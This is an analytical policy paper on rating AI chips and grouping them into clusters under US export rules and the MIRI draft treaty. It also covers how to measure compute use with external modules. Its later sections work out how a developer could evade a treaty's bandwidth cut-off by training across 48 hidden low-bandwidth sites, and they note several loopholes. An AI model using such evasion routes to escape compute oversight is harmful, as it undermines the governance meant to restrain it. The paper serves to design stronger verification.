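| Huawei Ascend 910C | 7 nm class | 12,032 | 1,330 | 9.0 |
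| Cerebras WSE-3 (estimate) | 5 nm | 253,000 | 46,225 | 5.5 |

NVIDIA's three full-speed chips have almost the same area, and density rises with each new process. Much of the increase comes from smaller transistors. The H100 has 80 billion, while the slightly larger A100 has 54 billion. The density of Google's chips also more than doubled when the company moved from 16 to 7 nanometres. A density limit therefore partly limits how advanced a factory may be, which suits an export control aimed at Chinese chipmaking better than a treaty between equals.

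Design also affects density, which ranges from about 6 to 15 among the 7-nanometre chips in the table. AMD gave much of the MI250's area to 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific computing needs but AI mostly doesn't. Cerebras gave much of its wafer to SRAM, which makes the wafer fast at running models but lowers its density below the A100's, although its TPP is about 50 times as high.

The WSE-3's density is also as uncertain as its TPP. The density would be 2.7 if each core did four multiply-accumulates per cycle, and 43 if the advertised speed were a dense rate.

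A chip made entirely with planar transistors has no defined density, because its counted area is zero. Google's first TPU, from 2015, was such a chip, with a TPP of 736 on about 331 square millimetres. Four of these dies in one package would have a TPP of 2,944. If their area counted, the density would be 2.2 and the package would be in the lower tier. Since it doesn't count, the formula divides by zero and the package is arguably in neither tier. Adding a 50-square-millimetre control die with non-planar transistors would not make the package compute any faster, but it would raise the density to 59 and put the package in the upper tier.

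Some makers don't publish die areas. Google gives none for Ironwood, so only a minimum performance density can be calculated. Current factory equipment can't print a die larger than about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, and Ironwood has two compute dies. If no other dies count, its performance density is at least 21.5. Exporters have the same difficulty with chips they didn't design. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells these exporters to authorise the Bureau to ask the designer, and adds that the Bureau probably has the figure already. A treaty body would start without these figures, but it could open a sample chip and measure the dies.

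### Density in a treaty that adds up chips

Under a cap on total TPP, ten chips with a TPP of 1,584 each together count as 15,840, the same as one H100. Splitting a chip gains the owner nothing, so the treaty doesn't need a test to prevent it. The American limit on remote access from November 2026 is also a total, of 12,000,000 TPP. The licence requirement there applies to chips in entry 3A090, as Morrison Foerster explain, and density matters only because it helps determine which chips those are.

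The problem would return if a treaty ignored chips below some TPP. With a floor of 1,600, an owner could hold any number of chips rated at 1,584 and declare none of them. A much lower floor would solve this more simply than a density test, because a small enough chip would be useless for large models however many the owner had.

Die area may still help inspectors. The H20 has the same 814 square millimetres of silicon as the H100 but only 15% of its TPP, so comparing their performance densities shows that most of the H20's capacity is missing or switched off. An inspector could then ask what prevents the owner from switching it back on. The register needs to record die area and manufacturing process for this purpose, even if the rating leaves them out.

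### Why generating text depends on memory

Engineers use a simple formula, the roofline model, to work out whether arithmetic or memory limits a program:

speed reached = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the number of operations a program does for each byte it fetches from memory. The H100 can do 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so a program needs about 296 operations per byte (990 ÷ 3.35) to run the chip at its peak. Below that, the chip's multipliers are idle some of the time because data doesn't arrive fast enough.

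A language model usually generates one token at a time. For each token, an ordinary model uses every parameter once, in one multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so the chip performs one operation for each byte it reads from memory. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so when serving a single user it reaches 3.35 trillion operations per second, about a third of 1% of its peak.

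Serving several users together raises the number of operations per byte, because the chip can fetch a parameter once and use it for everyone's next token. A hundred users give roughly 100 operations per byte. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doesn't change the number of users an H100 needs to reach its peak, because each parameter takes half as many bytes but the peak also doubles.

Training is different because the model processes thousands of tokens of existing text at once. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ operations. The two matrices and the result contain 3n² numbers, so the chip has to move 6n² bytes at 16 bits per number. That gives n ÷ 3 operations per byte. With n at 8,192, a plausible size for a large model, the ratio is about 2,700, nine times what the H100 needs. Arithmetic is then the limit, and TPP is a reasonable guide to speed.

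One important exception is mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only some of their parameters, so fewer tokens share each fetched parameter. A model that uses a tenth of its parameters per token needs to process about ten times as many tokens at once to keep the chip busy. The other exception is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers it generates. Generating those answers is the same work as serving users, so memory can limit that part of training.

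### The H20

NVIDIA kept the H20, its chip for China, outside both tiers of the October 2023 rule. Its TPP was just under the limit of 2,400, and its density was 2.9, under the limit of 3.2. But the rule did not limit memory, and NVIDIA gave the H20 a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, 19% more than the H100's. The H20 needs only 37 operations per byte read from memory to reach its peak performance.

The table applies the roofline formula to a model with 30 billion 16-bit parameters, which takes up 60 GB and fits on either chip. The figures are upper limits.

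| Users served at once | H100, tokens per second | H20, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 67 |
| 32 | 1,790 | 2,130 |
| 100 | 5,580 | 2,470 |
| 300 | 16,500 | 2,470 |

The H20 is faster than the H100 with up to about 44 users and much slower with hundreds. In training, where arithmetic speed is the limit, the H100 is 6.7 times as fast, which matches the ratio of their TPPs.

The last two rows overstate the H100's advantage because they ignore the key-value cache, the stored data that saves a model from reprocessing the whole conversation for every token. The chip has to read this cache separately for each user. In a model of this size, the cache takes up about 1 GB after a few thousand tokens. The chip then does about 60 billion operations for every gigabyte of cache it reads, so it can never exceed 60 operations per byte, however many users it serves. At that ratio, the H100 reaches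 about 200 trillion operations per second and the H20 reaches its full 148 trillion, which reduces the H100's advantage to 36%.

Under a cap on total TPP, groups of chips with the same total can differ widely in memory bandwidth. The MIRI draft would allow 107 H20s in place of 16 H100s. The H20s can do the same amount of arithmetic, but they have eight times the memory bandwidth and could generate up to eight times as much text. If a reinforcement-learning run on the H100s spent half its time generating answers, limited by memory bandwidth, and the other half limited by arithmetic speed, the H20s would finish it in 56% of the time.

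In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA directly that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. The government didn't change the published thresholds, so for a while the public rule didn't show where the limit was.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review only for chips with a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s and a TPP below 21,000. DRAM is ordinary computer memory, slower than SRAM but much cheaper per gigabyte. HBM is a type of DRAM.

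The total covers all DRAM connected to the chip, whether it is inside the package, like HBM, or on the circuit board, like the graphics memory in gaming cards. A maker therefore can't lower the total by moving memory out of the package.

DRAM that the chip reaches over a link to other equipment doesn't count if the exporter has already included that link in the chip's interconnect bandwidth. This could become a loophole, because the rule requires the exporter to declare interconnect bandwidth but doesn't limit it. A chip with 6,000 GB/s of directly attached memory could fetch data at another 2,000 GB/s from a memory box next to it and still pass.

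*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes both numbers as proxies for a chip's ability to train advanced AI. It argues that more bandwidth lets developers train larger models, use chips more efficiently and adopt mixture-of-experts designs. The roofline calculation supports the point about mixture-of-experts models. But extra bandwidth helps little in ordinary training on large matrices, and the bandwidth limit restricts text generation more than it restricts this kind of training.

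The table compares both numbers with the H100's 15,840 and 3,350. Huawei's 950 chips are the 32-core versions.

| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | H100-equivalents by TPP | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,840 | 4,800 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | 1.32 | 1.79 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 2.27 | 2.39 |
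| NVIDIA Rubin | 140,000 | 22,000 | 8.84 | 6.57 |
| Google TPU v6e | 14,688 | 1,640 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Google Ironwood | 36,912 | 7,370 | 2.33 | 2.20 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 3,200 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 7,776 | 4,000 | 0.49 | 1.19 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 7,776 | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 (estimate) | 253,000 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The Bureau appears to have set both limits just above the MI325X, which it names along with the H200 as an example of an eligible chip. Every chip in the table except the WSE-3 is either below both limits or above both. The bandwidth limit therefore has little effect on current products. It mainly affects future ones, since without it NVIDIA could build a successor to the H20 with low TPP and memory as fast as the B200's.

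### Huawei's own memory

Huawei's 950 series uses memory the company designed itself, HiBL in the 950PR and HiZQ in the 950DT. With equal numbers of cores, the two chips have the same TPP, but the 950DT has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth, so it can generate text up to 2.5 times as fast when bandwidth is the limit.

Huawei's HiBL and HiZQ memory are both stacked DRAM, so the American definition, which mentions HBM only as an example, covers them. That wording is a good model for a treaty. If the treaty instead limited "HBM bandwidth", the Chinese government could argue that HiBL and HiZQ are different products that don't follow the industry's HBM standard.

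Checking the declared bandwidth is harder. For standard memory, an inspector can count the stacks in an X-ray image and multiply by the maximum bandwidth in the standard, which is 819 GB/s per stack for HBM3. This gives an upper limit without running the chip. The method works for Huawei's memory only if Huawei discloses how wide and fast the connections are. Otherwise the inspector has to time large reads on a sample chip, and the owner may have slowed the memory down first.

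### Memory that is not DRAM

The WSE-3 has 44 GB of SRAM spread across the wafer, and Cerebras gives its bandwidth as 21 petabytes per second. That is more than 3,000 times the January 2026 rule's limit on total DRAM bandwidth, but none of it counts because SRAM isn't DRAM. Models that don't fit on the wafer can be stored in separate cabinets that do contain DRAM, but the wafer reaches that DRAM over a network link of about 150 GB/s, which counts as interconnect bandwidth, so the WSE-3's total DRAM bandwidth is still zero.

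This makes no difference to the WSE-3 under the American rule, since its TPP is far above 21,000. It would matter for a smaller chip of the same design. One made from six of the wafer's 84 die-sized areas would have a TPP of about 18,100 and an SRAM bandwidth of 1.5 million GB/s, and would pass both tests. The first chip from the American company Groq comes close to this, with no DRAM, a TPP of about 6,000, and 230 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 80,000 GB/s.

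Counting SRAM the same way as DRAM would be just as misleading. By that measure, one WSE-3 equals about 6,300 H100s. The roofline formula gives the wafer a ceiling of around 400,000 tokens per second for one user of a 20-billion-parameter model, whereas Cerebras advertises speeds in the low thousands. The formula omits the time data takes to pass through the model's layers in sequence, and on the wafer this delay matters far more than bandwidth.

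The H100 has SRAM too, roughly nine times as fast as its DRAM, but only tens of megabytes, so a large model's parameters have to stay in DRAM. A treaty could count only memory that is large enough to hold a model, for example at least 10 GB per chip. That would include the WSE-3 and leave out the H100's SRAM. Unfortunately, it would also leave out Groq's chips, which hold a model by splitting it across hundreds of chips. A treaty would also have to decide whether to count stacked flash memory, which isn't DRAM either and which several companies are developing for AI chips.

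### Whether to count memory

A treaty could include memory by rating each chip at the larger of its two H100-equivalents, one for compute and one for memory bandwidth. The H20's rating would rise from 0.15 to 1.19, the 950DT's from 0.49 to 1.19 and the 910C's from 0.76 to 0.96. The H200's would rise by 43% and the MI325X's by 36%. The newest American chips would hardly be affected, with the B200 rising by only 5% and Rubin and Ironwood staying the same, while the rating of Huawei's 950DT would more than double. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to refuse, particularly as a 950DT would count for more than an H100 even in a data centre that used it only for training, where it is half as fast.

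A separate limit on total memory bandwidth would avoid this distortion. Sixteen H100s have a combined 53,600 GB/s. If that were a second cap on unmonitored clusters, an owner could keep 13 H20s instead of 107, or 13 950DTs instead of 32. The limit for 950PRs would stay at 32. An owner could still do slightly better by combining specialised chips. Sixteen TPU v6es and six H20s fit under both caps, and the TPUs could train a model while the H20s generated text. But the total of each resource would stay below that of 16 H100s.

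Whether the second cap, on bandwidth, is worth adding depends on what the treaty is meant to stop. The MIRI draft bans large training runs, and for ordinary training 107 H20s are no faster than 16 H100s, so TPP alone is enough. The case for a bandwidth cap gets stronger as developers use more of their training compute for reinforcement learning, or if the parties also want to limit how many copies of a finished model a country can run.

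The parties could postpone this decision if the register recorded the size, type and bandwidth of every memory a chip uses, including SRAM. American exporters who apply under the January 2026 rule must already declare DRAM bandwidth, the capacity of the DRAM in the package, interconnect bandwidth and peak power. To cover Cerebras and Groq chips, the parties would have to add SRAM.

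## Deciding which chips count together

A limit on clusters applies to a group of chips, so a treaty has to add up their ratings. Both the MIRI draft and American licence applications use aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPP of every chip in the group. Deciding which chips belong in the group is harder than adding them up. If each building counted separately, someone with 100 H100s could put ten in each of ten buildings, link them, and stay under a limit of 16 H100s in every building. But counting every chip on the internet together would put chips owned by strangers in the same cluster.

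### Place, bandwidth and workload in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft requires monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,440 TPP. It counts chips as one cluster if any of these is true:

- The chips are in the same place.
- The bandwidth between their servers adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- The chips work together over a network.

Its examples include three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, which total 24 H100-equivalents, and a group of 32 TPU v6es, which totals 29.7. Two of the H100 servers total 16, which is exactly the limit, so they are exempt.

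The location test is the easiest to check, and it doesn't depend on cables, which an owner can plug in after the inspector leaves. But it also groups chips that belong to unrelated owners, since many companies rent server space in shared data centres. If three tenants each install one eight-chip H100 server, the building is over the limit even though each tenant is well under it. That seems acceptable, since the building's operator can register it once for everyone. The draft needs to define "co-located" so that it's clear whether ten buildings on one fenced campus count together.

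Any professionally built cluster passes the bandwidth test. An H100 server usually has eight network ports of 400 Gbit/s each, and one port alone is 16 times the 25 Gbit/s cut-off. For slower networks, the result depends on how an inspector adds up the bandwidth. Suppose several offices each have one server with a 1 Gbit/s connection. If the inspector adds up the connections, it takes 26 offices to exceed the cut-off. If the inspector adds up the bandwidth between every pair of servers, it takes only eight, because eight servers form 28 pairs. Two companies with 100 Gbit/s internet connections also arguably have more than 25 Gbit/s between them, even if they have never exchanged any data. The parties could avoid most of these problems by counting only private connections and leaving the public internet to the workload test.

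The workload test has no minimum bandwidth, so slowing down a link doesn't evade it. But to apply it, inspectors need to know what the chips are doing, whereas they can apply the other two tests by looking at a building and its cables.

Two phrases in the definition need rewording. The definition covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit. Read literally, all the chips in a country are a set, even if they aren't connected. This is probably a drafting error, because the draft's notes refer to interconnected chips. The definition also calls the total "effective" computing capacity. A party could use that word to argue that chips joined by slow links should count for less, although the draft calculates the total as a plain sum.

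### What the American rule adds up

The American rule of 19 November 2026 has a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 758 H100-equivalents. That is 47 times the MIRI draft's limit, but the MIRI draft counts the chips in a cluster, whoever uses them, while the American rule counts the compute that a data centre provides to companies based in China and certain other places.

The difference comes from the gap the rule was meant to close. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, the Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that renting out computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could therefore rent one in a third country. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*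 (2026) states that the rule's purpose is to close that route.

Because the rule counts access, a data centre with 100,000 H100s that rents 700 of them to Chinese companies is under the threshold, at about 11.1 million TPP. Renting out another 100 takes it over, to 12.7 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security includes "direct or indirect access", so an operator can't avoid the count by renting to a reseller who rents to the Chinese company. Morrison Foerster explains that a change of use that takes a data centre over the threshold after the chips have arrived also needs a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original export.

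It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them together. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) refers to compute provided to "a company", and Wiley Rein writes "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes "companies". The Bureau's introduction to the rule uses both the singular and the plural. If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 500 H100s in the same building, each has 7.9 million TPP and together they have 15.8 million. A licence is required only if the threshold applies to the combined total. A treaty should apply the threshold to all customers together, because one developer could otherwise stay under it by renting through several subsidiaries.

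TPP measures speed, so a limit on rented TPP must also specify whether it counts peak or average use. A customer who uses 1,500 H100s for twelve hours a day has 23.8 million TPP while running them and 11.9 million on average. The peak is the better figure for a limit on cluster size because it describes the machine the customer gets. The average matters only for a limit on total operations.

The threshold is high by the standards of the MIRI draft. At 40% utilisation and 16 bits, 758 H100s reach 10^24 operations in 39 days. A customer just below the American threshold could therefore complete several training runs a year of a size that the draft bans outright. The Bureau's threshold regulates access to large amounts of American compute, and it would be a poor starting point for a treaty meant to stop such runs.

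### Linked data centres

The American rule also adds up compute across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that operate as a unified whole over a network, sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether the Bureau would treat those sites as one, and whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

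At least one company already sells this kind of link as a product. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a system that connects two data centres 83 kilometres apart with 12 strands of optical fibre and presents them to customers as one logical cluster. The system is attractive because power, land and building permits for very large single sites are hard to get. If each site provided 500 H100s to Chinese companies, neither would exceed the American threshold alone, but the two together would. The MIRI draft would also count the two sites together, by the workload test and almost certainly by bandwidth.

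The American definition has no bandwidth figure, so an owner can't avoid it by installing a slightly slower cable. But it joins three features with "and", so the owner of two sites that exchange data only to train one model could argue that they aren't linked, because they don't necessarily balance workloads between them. The MIRI draft's workload test is better on this point, since working together on a job is enough.

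### One sum for very different machines

Makers connect their chips in different ways. In NVIDIA's NVL72 rack, copper cables and switches let each of 72 chips send data to any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 similarly connects 384 Ascend 910Cs, but it fills 16 racks and needs thousands of optical connections. The Atlas 950, which Huawei announced in September 2025, extends this to as many as 8,192 of its 950DT chips.

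Google connects neighbouring TPUs directly, without a switch. Each Ironwood chip is linked to six others, and data for a distant chip passes through the ones in between. Optical switches connect racks of 64 chips into a pod of up to 9,216, and Google can rearrange the connections to divide a pod among customers. Cerebras keeps nearly all of its links inside the wafer, where they carry about 27 million GB/s.

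The table shows each system's total TPP. Bandwidth is the total in both directions between one chip and the others in its system, except for the wafer, where it is the bandwidth of its connection to the outside. The Atlas 950 row uses the 32-core version of the 950DT. The chips in the GB200 rack are about 11% faster than the B200s on eight-chip boards, so each has a TPP of 40,000.

| System | Chips | Aggregate TPP | H100-equivalents | Bandwidth per chip (GB/s) | H100-equivalents weighted by bandwidth |
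|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 2.88 million | 182 | 1,800 | 364 |
| NVIDIA Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 10.1 million | 636 | 3,600 | 2,545 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 4.62 million | 292 | 784 | 254 |
| Huawei Atlas 950, full size | 8,192 | 63.7 million | 4,022 | 2,000 | 8,940 |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 340 million | 21,476 | 1,200 | 28,600 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 (estimate) | 1 | 0.25 million | 16 | 150 | 2.7 |

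The plain sum ignores the links between chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 counts as 1.6 GB200 racks, and would count the same if its owner removed the optical cables and used the chips separately. For a single large model, the sum overstates what the system with slower links can do, because its chips spend more time waiting for each other's results.

The last column is an attempt to correct for this. It multiplies each chip's TPP by its bandwidth relative to the H100's 900 GB/s, which lowers the CloudMatrix from 1.6 GB200 racks to 0.7. Chinese negotiators might like that result but dislike the effect on Huawei's newer chips. The 950DT has about half the H100's arithmetic speed, but its weighted rating would be 1.09 H100-equivalents because it has more than twice the link bandwidth.

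A single bandwidth figure per chip also doesn't show where the fast links end. An Ironwood chip's fast links reach across its whole pod of 9,216 chips. The same number of GB200 chips needs 128 racks, and bandwidth per chip typically drops from 1,800 GB/s within a rack to about 100 GB/s between racks. A rater could justify using either figure for the GB200. Counting the internal links of the wafer-scale WSE-3 would absurdly raise its rating from 2.7 H100-equivalents to about 475,000.

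Weighting chips by link speed would also give owners a reason to slow their links. A version of the H100 with 400 GB/s links would count as 0.44 H100-equivalents, so an owner could keep 36 of them outside a monitored facility instead of 16. Such a chip exists because an earlier American rule created a market for it.

### The 600 GB/s criterion

When the United States first controlled AI chips in October 2022, the controls covered only chips that met two conditions. A chip's TPP had to reach roughly today's threshold of 4,800, and its bandwidth to chips other than memory had to be at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions. NVIDIA's A100 had exactly 600 GB/s. The bandwidth condition was reasonable because chips that communicate slowly make a worse supercomputer, and it exempted fast chips that people use one at a time.

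Because a chip had to meet both conditions to be listed, a maker could take it off the list by slowing only its links. NVIDIA did this for its Chinese customers with chips such as the H800, which had the same arithmetic performance as the H100 but 400 GB/s links. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which had a combined TPP of 32.4 million but were not on the 2022 list.

With the slower links, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks, about 15%, to manage communication, and wrote much of the software for this themselves. Some of this would have been necessary on ordinary H100s too, so the loss from the slower links was probably well under 15%. A criterion that slows the other side so little is not very useful, and adopting it meant giving up the control on arithmetic.

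The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the bandwidth condition in its October 2023 revision, which took effect on 17 November, mainly because of evasion. A less noticed flaw was that the wording of the 2022 rule would have exempted the Cerebras wafer, which has by far the highest TPP of any chip discussed here. The wafer has slow outside links because it contains so much hardware that it rarely needs other chips.

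### How training got by with slow links

The MIRI draft's threshold of 25 Gbit/s (about 3 GB/s) is far below the old American criterion, so it would have covered the H800. The draft sets the threshold at a level where joint training used to be impractical, but newer training methods need much less bandwidth.

In the ordinary way of spreading training over several sites, each site has a complete copy of the model and processes different text. After every step, the sites add up their corrections to the parameters, so that all the copies stay identical. The bandwidth each site needs is roughly:

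bandwidth = 2 × parameters × bits per correction ÷ (steps between exchanges × seconds per step)

The factor of 2 is included because the corrections are sent twice, once to form the total and once to distribute it. For a model with 10 billion parameters, 32-bit corrections and steps of 23 seconds, each site needs about 28 Gbit/s of bandwidth.

With Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, each site trains on its own for many steps before the sites combine their accumulated corrections to the model's weights. With 100 steps between exchanges and 8 bits per correction, the same model needs only 0.07 Gbit/s per site, one four-hundredth as much.

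The American company Prime Intellect used these settings in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The training ran on up to 14 servers on three continents, each with eight H100s. The servers trained for 38 minutes and then spent almost eight minutes exchanging changes, at about 0.34 Gbit/s per server, so they were training 83% of the time. With servers only in the United States, the exchange took less than two minutes and the share of time spent training rose to 96%.

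INTELLECT-1 is a more serious problem for the MIRI draft than its size suggests. The run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, six times the level at which the draft requires approval, but only the workload test would have covered it if its 14 servers had each been in a different building. Each server had only 8 H100-equivalents, and the place test would not have grouped servers in different buildings. Their combined traffic was about 5 Gbit/s, a fifth of the cut-off.

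Later results extended the method to larger models and more kinds of training:

- In 2025, Google researchers trained models of up to 10 billion parameters with DiLoCo. Two copies did as well as ordinary training. More copies did slightly worse, but the penalty shrank as the models grew.
- Also in 2025, Prime Intellect used scattered computers for reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion parameters. Sending out a new version of the model took about 14 minutes at 0.59 Gbit/s, and the computers went on generating answers with the old version in the meantime.
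- In 2026, Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. This was more than 20 times as fast as exchanging corrections after every step over the same links.
- The largest run over the public internet, Covenant-72B, finished in 2026. It trained 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, with about 20 participants at a time, each using eight B200s. Exchanges took about 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, a loss of under 6%.

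Chips in distant data centres can train a model together with little loss of speed if the links between them are fast. In a 2025 demonstration, NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at 96% of the speed it got at a single site.

These percentages measure lost time and exclude any loss in model quality. The Google experiments suggest that this loss is small for a few sites, but there is much less evidence for dozens of sites and very large models. No public run over slow links has yet reached the level of the MIRI draft's ban. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations by the usual estimate, roughly half that level.

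### What is left of a bandwidth cut-off

Suppose a developer wants to break the ban with 48 hidden sites, each with 16 H200s and therefore exactly at the MIRI draft's limit. The model has 100 billion parameters, a step takes 20 seconds, and the sites exchange 4-bit changes every 100 steps:

- 2 × 100 billion × 4 bits ÷ (100 × 20 seconds) = 0.4 Gbit/s per site
- 48 × 0.4 = 19 Gbit/s in total, below the cut-off of 25
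- 48 × 16 = 768 H100-equivalents, which reach 10^24 operations in 38 days at 40% utilisation, or 46 days if the sites lose as much time as INTELLECT-1 did

A single site with 16 chips would need five years to finish the run. At 2025 H100 prices, the chips for all 48 sites would cost the developer at least $24 million. An ordinary office internet connection would carry the traffic. The method might work less well with 48 sites than with 20, but even if the developer had to double the number of operations to compensate, the run would take only three months.

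Lowering the cut-off doesn't help. To cover these sites, it would have to be below 0.4 Gbit/s per site, and many homes have faster connections than that. Nearly all chips with an internet connection can now train together, so a bandwidth cut-off can't identify which chips are able to.

A cut-off is still useful as a presumption. Chips linked at more than 25 Gbit/s count together, and the inspector doesn't need to show what they are doing. If the link is slower, the inspector needs evidence that the chips work on one job before they count together. The treaty can't treat a slow link as proof that two sites are independent.

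The MIRI draft allows for lowering the limit on unmonitored clusters, for example to 8 H100-equivalents. This would help, partly by limiting the memory at each site. With common methods, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the 100-billion-parameter model needs 1,600 GB. Sixteen H200s have enough memory, at 2,256 GB, but eight have only 1,128 GB. At the lower limit, the developer would have to split the model between sites, which normally takes far more bandwidth. But Pluralis reported in 2025 that it had compressed this traffic enough to train models with billions of parameters over links of 80 Mbit/s, and shorter number formats would reduce the memory needed, so a lower limit might help for only a few years.

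It would also make the search harder. According to the draft's notes, it is unclear whether inspectors could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Under the draft, parties would make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, but they wouldn't have to register every chip, because few chips are expected to remain unaccounted for once the large clusters are registered. Training over slow links weakens that argument. The 768 chips in the example are about 0.02% of four million, so even a very small unaccounted-for share would be enough. Registering individual chips down to a low TPP, wherever they are and however they are connected, is probably the better safeguard.

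### A site with three makers' chips

Suppose one data centre has NVIDIA, Huawei and Google chips, and provides all of them to Chinese companies:

| Chip | Number | TPP each | Total TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 400 | 15,840 | 6,336,000 | 400 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 300 | 12,032 | 3,609,600 | 228 |
| Google Ironwood | 100 | 36,912 | 3,691,200 | 233 |
| Total | 800 | | 13,636,800 | 861 |

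The site's total is 14% over the American threshold, but NVIDIA's chips, the largest share, reach only 53% of that threshold. An operator who checked each maker's chips separately would therefore find none of them over it. Under the MIRI draft, the site's total is 54 times the limit, and any one of the three makers' chips would be enough to require monitoring.

Whether the Huawei chips count toward the American total is mainly a legal question. EconoTimes notes that the rule defines products by their export classification and doesn't name a chipmaker. A 910C's TPP is high enough for the upper tier of entry 3A090, but an operator could argue that a chip made in China is outside American jurisdiction and shouldn't count. Without the 910Cs, the total is 10.0 million and the site needs no licence. A treaty should avoid the question by counting every AI chip on the site, wherever it comes from.

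All three kinds of server can use ordinary Ethernet, so these chips can form one cluster, though the operator might also object that they can't. Their fast links are incompatible, and nobody can plug an Ironwood chip into an NVIDIA rack, but the runs described above needed less than 1% of the bandwidth of a 400 Gbit/s port. The different speeds and number formats would make joint training awkward and probably less efficient. This is a weak reason for a discount because better software could remove most of the difficulty without any change an inspector would notice.

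A small disagreement about chip ratings can change the total more than differences in link speed. If the operator rated each 910C by one of its two dies, the Huawei share would fall to 1.8 million TPP and the whole site to 11.8 million, just under the threshold. Rating only the Ironwood chips this way would give almost the same result. Weighting by bandwidth would change the total only from 861 to 909 H100-equivalents, because the 910C's slower links and Ironwood's faster ones partly cancel out.

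How the site divides its chips among customers could matter just as much. If one Chinese company rents the H200s and 910Cs and another Chinese company rents the Ironwoods, the first has 9.9 million TPP and the second has 3.7 million. Neither exceeds the American threshold if it applies to each company separately, but the site exceeds it if all Chinese customers count together. If a European company rents the Ironwoods instead, the total counted toward the American threshold is 9.9 million on either reading.

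None of this affects the MIRI draft's sum, because the chips are in one place. For a treaty that limits clusters, location is the better basis for grouping chips, since inspectors visit buildings and rental contracts can change quickly. A cap on each country's total compute would also need a rule for chips that a company in one country rents in another, because otherwise both governments could leave them out of their totals. The simplest rule would count chips toward the total of the country where they are installed. The declaration for this site would then list the chips, their ratings, the network connections that leave the building, and how many chips foreign customers can use at once.

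## Measuring use with an external module

The mixed site's declaration lists what its 800 chips could do. A ban on training runs above 10^24 operations depends on what they actually did. An inspector can apply the formula from the first section (chips × time × peak rate × utilisation) to each kind of chip and add up the results. Suppose the site spends thirty days, or 2.592 million seconds, on one training job at 40% utilisation:

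| Chip | Number | 16-bit peak per chip (trillion operations per second) | Operations at 16 bits | Operations at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 400 | 990 | 0.41 × 10^24 | 0.82 × 10^24 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 300 | 752 | 0.23 × 10^24 | 0.47 × 10^24 |
| Google Ironwood | 100 | 2,307 | 0.24 × 10^24 | 0.48 × 10^24 |
| Total | 800 | | 0.88 × 10^24 | 1.77 × 10^24 |

With the same chips, time and utilisation, the job stays under the limit at 16 bits but exceeds it by 77% at 8 bits, because the MIRI draft counts every 8-bit operation in full. The true figure could also lie in between. The only 8-bit format on Huawei's 910C is INT8, which the large 8-bit training runs don't use, so the owner might run the 910Cs at 16 bits and the other chips at 8. The total would then be 1.53 × 10^24 operations.

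The inspector can count the chips, time them and look up their peak rates in the register. Format and utilisation are much harder to establish from outside.

### What a module can observe

Electrical power is the easiest thing to measure. A few standard meters can cover a whole data centre, but they also record the power used by cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment, which the inspector then has to subtract. Measuring each chip separately avoids this, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that it may mean redesigning the servers to fit thousands of small devices between chips and power supplies.

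A network tap records data moving between chips. The traffic most typical of training is the exchange of corrections to the model. It usually stays inside the building, so a tap on the internet connection would miss it. Taps on the fast internal links would need a different design for each maker, since NVIDIA, Huawei and Google each use their own type of link. On a Cerebras wafer, traffic between cores never leaves the silicon, so a tap can't record it. But if a model is too large for the wafer, its parameters stream in from outside cabinets, and a tap could record each pass.

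The module can also monitor the connection to the host, the ordinary processor that sends the AI chip its programs and training text. Finally, it can record timing. A large training run alternates between computing and exchanging corrections, often about once a second, so its power use rises and falls regularly.

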